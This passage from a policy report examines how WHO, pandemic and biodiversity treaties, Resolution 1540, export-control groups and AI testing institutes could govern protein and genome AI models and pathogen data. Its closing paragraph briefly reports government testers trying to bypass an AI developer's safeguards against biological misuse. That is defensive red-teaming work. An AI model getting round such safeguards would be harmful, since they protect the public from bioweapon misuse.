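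A technical advisory group of outside experts advises WHO on dual-use research and the use of the framework. Like the OPCW's advisers, it could study a class of biological AI tools fairly quickly, without waiting for every member state to agree on the question. However, it cannot make a developer hand over a model, and as a part-time panel it would need a laboratory to do any testing.

WHO's best-known guidance on AI, issued in 2021 and 2024, deals with medicine, including patient privacy, biased diagnoses and chatbots that give bad medical advice. WHO's updated guidance on laboratory biosecurity, also from 2024, includes AI among the new technologies that laboratories should consider. None of these documents sets a test that a protein or genome model should pass before release. WHO could add one as a supplement to the 2022 framework, and many countries that lack their own experts would probably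 use it.

### Money and members

The United States, for years WHO's largest donor, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the 194-member organization and declared its withdrawal complete a year later. It separately rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025. Argentina has also announced that it is leaving WHO.

The loss of American money forced large cuts. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion originally planned, and members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent. WHO's budget of $2.1 billion a year is still about 1,500 times that of the Biological Weapons Convention. But donors reserve much of it for particular diseases or programmes, and WHO would find it hard to justify hiring people to examine genome models while it is cutting staff who work on malaria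 and tuberculosis.

WHO's loss of the United States as a member matters more than its loss of American funding, because American laboratories produce many of the leading biological AI tools. Those laboratories can still follow WHO's advice, but the US government, which regulates and funds them, no longer helps to write it and has less reason to enforce it.

### Would a security role discourage reporting?

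Health officials often worry that countries would report fewer outbreaks to the WHO if it had security duties. A health ministry reports an unusual illness because it expects help. If the report could also lead to an accusation that the country's scientists had misused an AI tool, the ministry might wait until it knew more. An epidemic can grow considerably during a delay of a few weeks.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 gives the worry some support, because cooperation got worse once the inquiry included the possibility of a laboratory accident. An international team convened by WHO visited Wuhan in early 2021. That July, China rejected WHO's plan for a second study, which included audits of laboratories in the city.

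Other cases suggest different causes. China was slow to report SARS in 2002 and 2003, when there was no such accusation to fear. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 quickly in 2021, and other countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Embarrassment, lost trade and unfairness can all discourage reporting, even without a security investigation.

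WHO has also done security work for decades. After smallpox was eradicated, countries agreed to keep the remaining virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams have inspected both, a WHO committee reviews proposed experiments, and WHO recommendations limit how much of the virus's DNA any other laboratory may hold. There is little sign that this oversight has made countries less willing to report other diseases. But the case is small and unusual, because it involves two known sites whose governments agreed to the inspections.

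These examples suggest that the danger comes from making WHO judge a government's conduct, and that advising on AI models is much less risky. WHO could publish a method for assessing genome models, or assess a class of them, without asking any health ministry to admit to anything. It would be unwise to have the officials who receive outbreak reports also decide whether a country has broken a rule on AI.

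### The pathogen-sharing system

Indonesia's complaint about bird flu also explains much of the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. In 2011, countries agreed on an arrangement for influenza under which companies that use WHO's laboratory network contribute money and products. The new agreement would extend the idea to other pathogens through a system called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS.

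Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they were making for a pandemic, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to need. The agreement leaves the details to an annex, which countries have not finished.

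The annex was due in May 2026, but negotiators ran out of time. The extension has delayed the whole treaty because countries can't sign and ratify it without the annex, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. After another round of talks in November, members repeated their commitment to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty states must then ratify the treaty before it comes into force. WHO's tobacco treaty needed 40 ratifications and came into force 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, counting from May 2027, the Pandemic Agreement would come into force in early 2029.

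Some of the unfinished details would determine how AI developers get pathogen data. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports for the advocacy group Third World Network that the September talks covered which laboratories and sequence databases should take part and the make-up of an advisory group, but ended without consensus. Countries were also still discussing how to define "pathogen with pandemic potential". The September draft covered any pathogen that could sustain transmission in humans and cause a pandemic emergency. A note in the draft left open whether to list examples and whether to exclude influenza.

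The choice of databases is the closest the system comes to controlling access to training data. WHO could recognise only databases that require users to register. Many developing countries favour registration because they want to trace which companies benefited from a sequence. Other countries, and many scientists, prefer databases that anyone can use anonymously. The dispute is about sharing benefits, but a list of users would also help someone investigate the misuse of a model.

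AI also complicates the bargain. A company that makes a vaccine from one country's virus clearly owes that country something. But if a developer trains a model on a million sequences and a different company uses the model to design a vaccine, it is much harder to say which sequences mattered. A rule that applies only to vaccine makers would collect benefits once there is a product to share, but it would leave the developer with no obligations.

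### Who pays for digital sequences

The Convention on Biological Diversity has 196 parties and, unlike the Pandemic Agreement, has been in force since 1993. The United States signed it but never ratified it. One of the convention's aims is to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly, and its Nagoya Protocol applies this aim to physical samples. If a country requires permission to collect its plants or microbes, a company generally has to get that permission and agree with the country on what to give in return.

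Sequencing weakened that arrangement, because once a scientist has put an organism's DNA sequence into a public database, a company on another continent can use it without obtaining the organism. The treaty's negotiators call such data digital sequence information. Genome and protein models are trained on it, and may learn from sequences that originated in almost every country.

In 2024 the parties agreed in Cali, Colombia, on a fund to collect money from companies that benefit from sequence data. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reports that delegates from 177 nations accepted that such companies "should" pay. Lobbyists kept the payments voluntary, though a country can make them compulsory in its own law. The recommended amount is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. The decision covers larger companies in sectors such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, and names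 AI services that use sequence data. Universities and public databases don't have to pay, so most academic developers of biological AI tools are exempt.

The 2026 conference, held in Yerevan, Armenia, in October, repeated the recommended rates. It left several questions about how the system works to be negotiated before the next conference, according to the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. The conservation group WWF, cited in Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*, said companies had pledged only $10,000 by the time the meeting closed. The goal is at least $1 billion a year. Reaching it at a rate of 0.1 percent of revenue would take contributions from companies with combined revenue of $1 trillion.

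The Cali Fund would make little difference to safety even if every company paid, because it puts a price on the profitable use of data whether or not the data is dangerous. A developer could pay in full, train a model on sequences from human viruses and publish the weights without breaking the fund's rules. But the parties have established that an international body can make recommendations about the use of digital sequences, which had been in doubt for years.

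### Consent for modified organisms

The biodiversity treaty's Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, deals with what people build from such sequences. It covers living modified organisms, which it defines as living things with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. Its definition of a living thing includes viruses, so a bacteriophage with a genome designed by Evo 2 would probably count.

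Before an exporter first sends such an organism abroad for deliberate release into the environment, the importing country must consent. The procedure works as follows:

1. The exporter, or its government, sends a notification that describes the organism and its intended use, with an assessment of the risks.
2. The importing country acknowledges it within 90 days.
3. Within 270 days of the notification, the country approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or gives itself more time.

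If the country doesn't reply, that doesn't count as consent. The country bases its decision on a scientific assessment of the risks, but it may refuse when the science is uncertain.

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to design a virus that kills a bacterium harmful to rice. If it ships the virus to another country for use in the fields, the protocol's consent procedure applies. If it ships the virus to a sealed laboratory, the procedure doesn't apply, although the importing country may have its own rules. If the company emails the genome sequence and a local supplier makes the virus, the procedure doesn't apply either, because no modified organism has crossed a border. The protocol would still call for the country to manage the risks of releasing the virus on its own territory, but nobody abroad would have needed its permission.

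The United States isn't a party to the protocol either, but American exporters still need consent from importing countries whose laws apply its rules. The procedure gives governments the right to be told about a release in advance and to refuse it, which none of the other bodies described so far offers. However, it applies to organisms one shipment at a time, and there is no equivalent for a model that could design thousands of them.

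### Synthetic biology and AI in Yerevan

Since creating a first expert group in 2014, governments have discussed whether the biodiversity treaty needs more rules for synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. Many developing countries fear that they will bear the risks while a few rich countries hold the research and patents, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). Third World Network reports that a later expert group chose five priority topics, including the use of AI and machine learning in synthetic biology, engineered genes that spread through wild populations, and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife. The group proposed several precautionary policies and called for deeper assessments.

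The parties' scientific advisers met in Nairobi at the end of July 2026 to prepare a decision and could not agree on whether the expert work should continue. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), the draft they sent to Yerevan gave the conference two options. It could create a new expert group, whose possible subjects included AI, computational biology and how these combine with synthetic biology, or decide that no group was necessary. Some delegates refused to discuss what the group would do because they thought this would amount to agreeing to create it. One delegation wanted to spend the money on bringing people from developing countries to the treaty's main meetings.

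The advisers also admitted in the draft that, after 12 years of expert groups, governments had no clear method for spotting the latest technical developments and judging their effect on biodiversity. That amounted to conceding that nobody was performing the scientific assessment function properly.

Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms among the roughly 50 agenda items on which the conference adopted decisions, but doesn't specify which option the parties chose. Under the more ambitious option, a panel of three or four experts from each region would advise on AI's effects on nature. The panel could produce a useful report on engineered microbes in the wild, but it would have no authority over developers, and human pandemics would be marginal to its subject. The next conference is in Quito in 2028, according to The Straits Times'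 *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action*, so the parties would have to wait two years to act on the panel's findings.

### A proposal to restrict the most dangerous data

The Pandemic Agreement and the biodiversity treaty both mainly aim to get data or its benefits to more people. A group of researchers instead wants to restrict access to a small part of that data. Their plan appeared in *Science* in February 2026, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

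| Level | Data, in general terms | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
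| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and severity, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use, with work in a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

The argument for restricting data starts from experiments in which developers left some of it out of training. The protein model ESM3, for example, did worse on tasks about viruses when its training data excluded viral proteins. But anyone who can download the missing data can add it later, as researchers did with Evo 2. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore conclude that someone has to control the data before it reaches developers.

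At the upper levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff or software would check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY system already lets researchers analyse patients' medical records in this way. Training a large AI model takes more computing than a statistical study and, according to the proposal, may need special computing clusters. Scientists would also not be allowed to take away the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, because anyone who had the weights would have much of what could be learned from the data.

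In the United States, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules on pathogen data for private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Researchers could appeal the committee's decision.

The restrictions would apply only to new data. Databases around the world already hold enormous numbers of viral sequences, which no one could recall. The plan therefore depends on future experiments producing data that is much more useful to a model than what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues think they will, because it is hard to tell from a genome alone how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. Experiments that measure those traits directly are expensive and fairly rare. But they concede that some models already predict from sequences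 alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce, and that they would have to revise the levels if models learned enough from ordinary sequences. Nobody has yet tested systematically which kinds of data matter most.

### The cost to public health

One objection to restricting data on dangerous viruses is that the people who most need it are usually trying to stop those viruses. Vaccine designers want to know which changes help a virus escape immunity, and scientists at surveillance laboratories want to know whether a new variant spreads faster. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a commentary published within days of the *Science* article, calls the conflict between tiered access and rapid sharing in an outbreak "a genuine tension".

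Scientists have reason to expect delays. The US National Institutes of Health uses committees to decide who may see private human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the committees can take months and that researchers have found some decisions arbitrary. The delay would probably be worst for a small laboratory in a poor country, which may have no security officer to handle the application and no well-known institution to vouch for it.

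The proposal would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak and set deadlines for decisions at other times. The exemption would help once everyone knew there was an outbreak. Unless it took effect automatically, it would help less in the first days, when officials may not have identified the virus or agreed that the outbreak is significant. It also does nothing for research between outbreaks, when scientists develop vaccines meant to work against a whole family of viruses. After an outbreak ends, the data will still be on thousands of computers, so each epidemic would permanently release some of the information the upper levels were supposed to protect.

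The objection is weaker at Level 1. GISAID, a database that many laboratories use for influenza and COVID-19 sequences, has long required users to register and accept conditions. It still received millions of coronavirus genomes during the pandemic, so registration doesn't have to prevent rapid sharing. Its bitter disputes with scientists who lost access are a good argument for the independent appeals in the proposal.

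Level 1 needs to be narrower. It covers nearly all new sequences of animal and plant viruses, including those that veterinary and farming laboratories produce routinely. A light registration rule might be tolerable for that much data, but the proposal also lists logging every use, limiting downloads and scoring each user's risk. Those measures would be a lot of work for information that mostly resembles what is already public.

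### When one rule says share and another says restrict

If both systems are in force and a hospital laboratory finds an unknown virus in several patients with pneumonia, the country's government should quickly share a sample and the sequence under the PABS system. The sequence would be at Level 1 of the data levels, so users would have to identify themselves to download it from the database. The two systems would conflict only if the PABS system required anonymous access.

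A few weeks later, a laboratory abroad uses the sample to measure which mutations would help the virus spread. Vaccine makers want the results, and so does the country where the patients fell ill. The results belong at Level 3 or 4, and PABS is meant to cover largely the same pathogens that have the strictest data levels. The published aim of PABS is to share pathogens and their genetic sequences, so it might not cover later experimental results. That would avoid a direct legal conflict, but the country that supplied the virus could have to ask a foreign committee for permission to see the results from its own sample.

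Developing countries would have good reason to reject such a system, but an agreement could prevent this by guaranteeing the country of origin access to the secure environment, with public money to pay for it. A log of who used which data would help officials trace a leak and help countries work out who had benefited.

The members of the Pandemic Agreement would be best placed to settle the rules on pandemic pathogen data. The biodiversity treaty's parties have a broader subject and meet only every two years, and the Nagoya Protocol already gives way to specialised agreements that are consistent with its aims. The Biological Weapons Convention covers security, but any member can block a decision. Before May 2027, the annex's negotiators could allow WHO-recognised databases to check their users and let countries hold a short list of hazardous experimental data in secure environments. If they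 instead require all data to be published openly, countries that later adopt data levels may have to break one rule to follow the other.

Even a good compromise would depend on the people who run the databases. Three large public collections, in the United States, Europe and Japan, exchange their sequences daily and let anyone use them without restriction. Restricting a file at one would achieve nothing if the other two still offered it. The American collection belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The United States has left WHO and never joined the biodiversity treaty, so neither body's members can bind the NIH. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write the first version of the rules if Congress is slow to act.

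## Security Council Resolution 1540 and the export control groups

Unlike the biodiversity treaty, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) binds every UN member, including the United States. It obliges governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, partly by controlling exports that could help make them. It largely leaves others to decide what to control. For biology, the most influential decisions come from the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that keeps common lists of sensitive organisms, equipment, software and technology.

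Export licensing is a form of access control, because an official decides whether a particular customer abroad may have a particular item.

### What every state must do

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose duties on all UN members in response to a threat to peace. Israel, which hasn't joined the Biological Weapons Convention, therefore has the same duties under the resolution as the Convention's members. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a briefing paper from the London think tank Chatham House, contrasts this route with the slow process of making treaties. It also says that the resolution's effect depends largely on whether its monitoring committee and supportive governments can get it implemented worldwide.

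Resolution 1540 bars governments from supporting non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, develop or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does. They must control "related materials" by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports, with penalties for violations.

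Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as any person or organisation that acts without a state's lawful authority in activities the resolution covers. This can include a company or university laboratory as well as a terrorist group. The resolution therefore already requires states to punish a developer who knowingly trains a protein model for people planning an attack, even if no control list mentions the model. For a developer who means no harm, the relevant duties are those on related materials.

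### Which tools count as related materials

The resolution defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" cover or that appear on national control lists, and that someone could use to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. A genome model could plainly help with design, but the definition excludes any biological AI tool that is on no list and under no treaty or arrangement, however dangerous it is. If the definition covered everything that could be used for weapons, states would have to control every fermenter and biology textbook.

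Listing a tool would change its legal position, and there are several ways to do it.

| Who acts | What it takes | Which states would have to control the tool |
|---|---|---|
| One government, on its own control list | A national decision | That state; a duty on others is doubtful |
| The Australia Group, on its common lists | Consensus among 42 countries and the European Union | Arguably all 193 UN members |
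| The Security Council, in a new resolution | Nine votes and no veto | All 193 UN members |

The national route is the easiest. The United Arab Emirates is not in the Australia Group, but its export control schedule, *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025), cites the group and includes a category for items the country controls on its own initiative. Any government could add a model to a category like that. Resolution 1540 doesn't specify whose national list counts. If any list were enough, one government could create duties for 192 others, so the more sensible reading is that each state is responsible only for items on its own list.

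An entry on the Australia Group's lists would have a wider effect, because the group is multilateral. But Smith and colleagues note that the lists are not binding, and a non-member such as China could object that it never agreed to them. Resolution 1540 also calls only for "appropriate" controls, which gives a reluctant government wide discretion over how strict to make them.

The definition's wording raises a further problem, because it mentions technology but not software, and export lists usually treat the two as separate categories. The ordinary meaning of "technology" is broad enough to include a trained model, and a government could avoid the argument by listing the model's weights as technology.

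The 1540 Committee, made up of the Security Council's 15 members, reports on how states carry out the resolution. It can't add a tool to the resolution's definition on its own, because the definition refers to lists that others keep and nothing in the text lets the committee write one. It can publish voluntary guides, and it approved the first, on export controls, in September 2025. If no committee member objected, a later guide could suggest that governments consider biological AI tools.

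The Council reserved the right to take further decisions, so it could name biological AI tools in a new resolution and bind every state at once. The United States and China each have a veto, so both would first have to agree that their own developers needed the controls.

### The committee's reports and its staff

States report to the committee on the measures they have taken or plan to take. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 states had sent at least one report by November 2025 and eight had not. Thirty-nine states had submitted voluntary action plans. Fewer states keep their information up to date. Using figures from a 2022 review, Smith and colleagues count 124 that had sent anything after their first report.

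These figures measure paperwork, and a state can report a law that it only intends to pass. The committee has no inspectors to check whether customs officers enforce reported laws. Its experts compile a table of each country's laws from the reports and other official information, visit countries that invite them, and match requests for help with offers from other states.

The committee's mandate runs until the end of November 2032, and it must complete a comprehensive review by December 2027. The review would be a natural time to ask governments whether their control lists cover any biological AI tools. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that work has begun on updating the country tables.

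The committee should have nine experts but had six in March 2026, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The experts' proposals go through a no-objection procedure, so any committee member can block them. The United States wants to loosen this supervision, while Russia insists that the committee direct the experts strictly. American diplomats have complained that one member's opposition kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

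In 2025 the committee went through six drafts of a work programme without agreeing on one. Its chair told the Council that August that members were still trying to approve the programme for the year ending in January 2026, according to the United Nations. The British diplomat who helped prepare the 2026 programme told UNODA that it passed after a single draft, partly because it deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. New controls on AI models would probably be one of those subjects.

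UNODA's staff have been more willing to discuss AI. In June 2026 they took part in a University of Warwick symposium on how AI and intangible transfers (software, data or know-how crossing a border without a physical shipment) are changing how the resolution is implemented. They have also proposed an AI tool to help officials recognise controlled items, and are seeking partners and money for it. The tool would need close supervision. Smith and colleagues report that publicly available AI assistants often misclassify products, because control lists are full of conditions and exceptions.

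### How the Australia Group chooses what to control

The Australia Group began in 1985, after a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that Western companies had supplied some of the ingredients and equipment. It expanded its scope to include biological weapons in 1991. The group has grown from 15 founding participants to 42 countries and the European Union (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). The United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and India all belong, so the group includes many of the countries where developers build biological AI tools, though China and Russia are not members.

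Countries outside the group can adopt its rules by declaring that they adhere to them. Only Kazakhstan had done so until 2025, when Albania and Montenegro followed. Many others copy the group's lists without declaring adherence.

The Australia Group has five common control lists. Two cover chemicals and chemical equipment, two cover dangerous organisms and toxins, and one covers biological equipment and its related software and technology. A biological AI tool would fit best on the last list.

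Technical experts usually discuss a proposal for a new entry first, considering how someone could misuse the item and whether a definition can separate it from harmless products. Licensing and policy officials then decide on the proposal by consensus at the group's Implementation Meeting, generally without needing further approval from the annual plenary. The group meets about twice a year but has occasionally changed the lists between meetings through a silence procedure. Each government must then write any change into its own rules. Britain publishes its version in the *Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025), whose ten dual-use categories run from nuclear materials to aerospace and include none specifically for biology or AI.

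A 2021 US export control is a partial precedent for listing biological design software. Following a decision by the Australia Group, the United States began to control software that runs certain DNA synthesis machines and can design functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The rule covers only software for machines already on the control lists, so it wouldn't cover a protein model that runs on an ordinary computer.

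A general entry for biological AI tools would be much harder to write. List entries rely on technical measurements, such as a fermenter's volume, and experts have not agreed on how to measure how much a model could help a weapons maker. Brockmann observes that governments hesitate to list a technology that is still changing, partly because they fear losing scientific cooperation and business. Many prefer to talk to developers and use broader controls based on the customer's purpose.

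At the Australia Group's June 2026 plenary in Paris, participants updated the control lists and discussed AI, noting "both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026), but the group did not announce an entry for AI models. A statement from another of its plenaries has almost the same sentence about AI, so there is little sign that the group's position has changed.

### From a list entry to a licence

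The Australia Group doesn't issue licences. National officials do, by a procedure that is broadly similar in most member countries:

1. The exporter compares its product with the national control list.
2. If the product is on the list, the exporter applies for a licence and names the recipient and the intended use.
3. Officials consider the recipient's record, any weapons activity in the destination country and the risk that someone will divert the product.
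4. They grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.
5. If they refuse, they notify the other members, which agree to consult them before approving essentially the same sale.

The last step, called the no-undercut policy, stops a buyer refused by one country from quietly getting the same product from another.

A global licence lets an exporter send certain items to certain recipients repeatedly without applying for each sale. A general licence lets any exporter who meets its conditions export without applying, as long as the exporter keeps records and makes the required declarations.

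Under catch-all controls, officials can also require a licence for an unlisted product if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer may want it for a weapon. Most biological AI tools are unlisted, so these are the main export controls that could apply to them. They suit a suspicious order from a known customer, but do little when a developer has thousands of users and no reason to suspect any of them.

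### Software, publication and basic research

Export law covers electronic transfers as well as physical shipments. Global Sanctions, a legal information site, lists email, video calls, downloads and access among the ways to transfer controlled software or technology abroad. The US Code of Federal Regulations also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a laboratory might need a licence before a visiting foreign scientist could study an unpublished model.

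An older version of the same American rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Part 730*, gives sending "non-public data" abroad electronically as another example of an export. The word "non-public" matters because the Australia Group's controls on software and technology exclude anything in the public domain, meaning anything people can obtain without restrictions on sharing it further. Ordinary copyright isn't such a restriction, so a model under a standard open-source licence can still be in the public domain.

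The group also excludes technology that is basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not for a specific practical purpose. A model built to study how genes evolved might qualify, but one built to design drugs probably wouldn't, at least until its developer published it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), the American rulebook, likewise deals with published material and fundamental research in separate sections.

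Courts have rarely tested where research ends and publication starts. In the best-known case, the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier in 2012 that he needed an export licence before he could publish a study of how bird flu might spread between mammals. He argued that it was basic research, but applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government had been right. Governments can therefore try to require a licence for publication, but a developer would have a respectable argument against it.

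### The same model, closed and open

Suppose a German company builds a model that predicts how mutations would affect a dangerous animal virus, and the Australia Group has put such models on its export control list. A vaccine institute in Vietnam wants to use the company's model.

At first the company sells the model as a closed service. The weights stay on a server in Germany, and the institute sends requests and receives predictions. The company applies to Germany's export control office for a licence and describes the institute's project. Officials can set an expiry date, limit the licence to named scientists and require the company to record their requests. If the requests later stop matching the project, the company can close the account and the office can withdraw the licence. If the office refused the licence, the French government would learn of the refusal before approving a similar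 sale by a French competitor.

Export controls may not cover the use of a hosted model from abroad, because the user never receives the software. American officials have generally held that a customer who runs a program on the provider's computer has not imported it, although the program's output could itself be controlled technology. A government that wants to license hosted biological tools should therefore state in its rules that remote use counts as a transfer.

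A year later the company decides to release the weights. It would still need a licence to send them privately to a partner in Vietnam. But once it posts them on a public website with no limit on copying, they are in the public domain and the exclusion applies. Anyone can then download them without a licence or an account that could be closed, including the institute and people the German office would have refused.

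An export office is poorly suited to intervene before a model is published. Its officials are trained to judge customers and destinations, but a decision on publication depends on what anyone could do with the model.

The exclusion also discourages careful release, because publishing the weights in full would require no licence. If the company instead released them only to registered users who promised not to pass them on, the model would not be in the public domain, and foreign users could need licences.

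Governments could correct much of this with a general licence that let developers share a listed model with users in most countries without separate applications, provided they checked each user's identity and purpose and kept records. Managed access would then be the easy way to comply. Developers could still publish everything, but the rules would no longer reward them for it.

### The American rule on model weights

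In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It mostly covered advanced chips, but it also created the first US export control on AI model weights. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, with exceptions for some allies. The rule listed weights as technology, which would fit the wording of Resolution 1540.

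The control never applied in practice because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The rule would have done little about biological AI tools anyway, because it exempted open-weight models and its threshold suited the largest general-purpose systems. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on nine trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold.

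An earlier American measure suited biological models better. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a threshold a thousand times lower. Evo 2 would have been well above it. But the order did not require a licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

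In January 2025 the Bureau also placed new controls on certain advanced instruments for analysing cells and proteins, partly because they produce the kind of high-quality data that developers need to train biological AI tools. A licensing office can deal with these instruments in the normal way, because each is a physical object with a buyer and a delivery address, but the controls don't cover the data the instruments produce.

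### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a similar group for conventional weapons and related dual-use goods. It dates from 1996 and has 42 members. It covers computers and electronics, so it has more experience with software than the Australia Group. Its controls also exclude software in the public domain.

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain tools used for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording could also stop them from sharing information about flaws they were trying to fix, and members narrowed the controls in 2017. A carelessly worded control on AI models of viruses could hinder vaccine designers in the same way.

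Russia belongs to Wassenaar, which also decides by consensus. Brockmann reports that the consequences of the invasion of Ukraine have hampered every export control group except the Australia Group. Some Wassenaar members have responded by introducing matching national controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment without waiting for a formal decision. Governments could do the same for a narrow class of biological AI tools. This would be quicker than reaching consensus, but each government could drop its controls at any time.

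### The dispute over refused exports

Many importing countries think that groups like these deny them technology they have a right to under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. China has taken up the complaint and put forward three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology. According to Brockmann, outsiders have seen the Australia Group as secret, exclusive and rather like a cartel. Its members choose who may join, discuss export refusals in private and set standards that affect everyone else. A country must make, export or trans-ship controlled items to join, so one that only buys them doesn't qualify.

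The exporters reply that the group itself does not block exports, because each government decides on its own licences. The group's guidelines commit members not to obstruct trade that could not contribute to weapons or terrorism. In its 2026 statement, the group also says that controls make sensitive trade possible by giving sellers confidence in where their products will go. Brockmann mentions research suggesting that countries with thorough export controls have become more trusted partners for advanced technology.

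Resolution 1540 partly supports both positions. Its preamble says that preventing proliferation "should not hamper international cooperation" for peaceful purposes, and that peaceful aims should not be used as a cover for proliferation. The argument has continued in Geneva for decades, and according to CBW Events, no text on the issue has ever pleased everyone.

The complaint is hard to judge because the group keeps its members' refusals confidential. An importing country can see that its scientists waited months for a machine, but it can't compare its refusal rate with other countries'. Members could publish yearly totals by destination and type of product without identifying customers. If the totals showed few refusals, the exporters' case would be much stronger.

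For biological AI tools, the complaint applies most strongly to closed services. Some companies may exclude whole countries to avoid the cost of checking users, and a general licence for managed access would give them less reason to do so. Exclusion is also a security concern, because an institute that can't get an account will probably download an open-weight model instead, and no exporting government will then know how the institute uses it.

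## Intergovernmental bodies for AI testing and regulation

An export office can find out who wants a model but cannot determine its capabilities. Several governments have created institutes that test AI models, sometimes before release, and ten members now cooperate in an international network. The European Union can fine the developers of some models. The United Nations has a new scientific panel on AI, and the United States and China have begun official talks on AI risks. Governments designed all of these mainly for general-purpose AI, so coverage of protein and genome models is uneven.

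### The network of government institutes

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members now describe their shared subject as the science of measuring AI.

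The network has no founding treaty and no laboratory, and the national institutes do the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, while some other members are much smaller. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) says that CAISI will keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network. Any government office would do the same, but other members might question CAISI's impartiality if they ever had to agree on a bad result for an American model.

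In a joint test, one or two institutes write the method, and the others run it on the same models and compare their results. The first exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 and covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In 2025 members checked whether the safeguards of two language models worked in ten languages, with people reviewing the automatic scoring. Another exercise that year tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private information and hacking. None of the three dealt with biology, but exercises like these help institutes find out why they get different scores from the same model.

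Some members have worked in pairs to test AI models on biology. Before Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were released in late 2024, the American and British institutes tested both models, including on biological research problems. In some of those tests the model could use bioinformatics software, much as an agent would use a biological AI tool. British testers later tried to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

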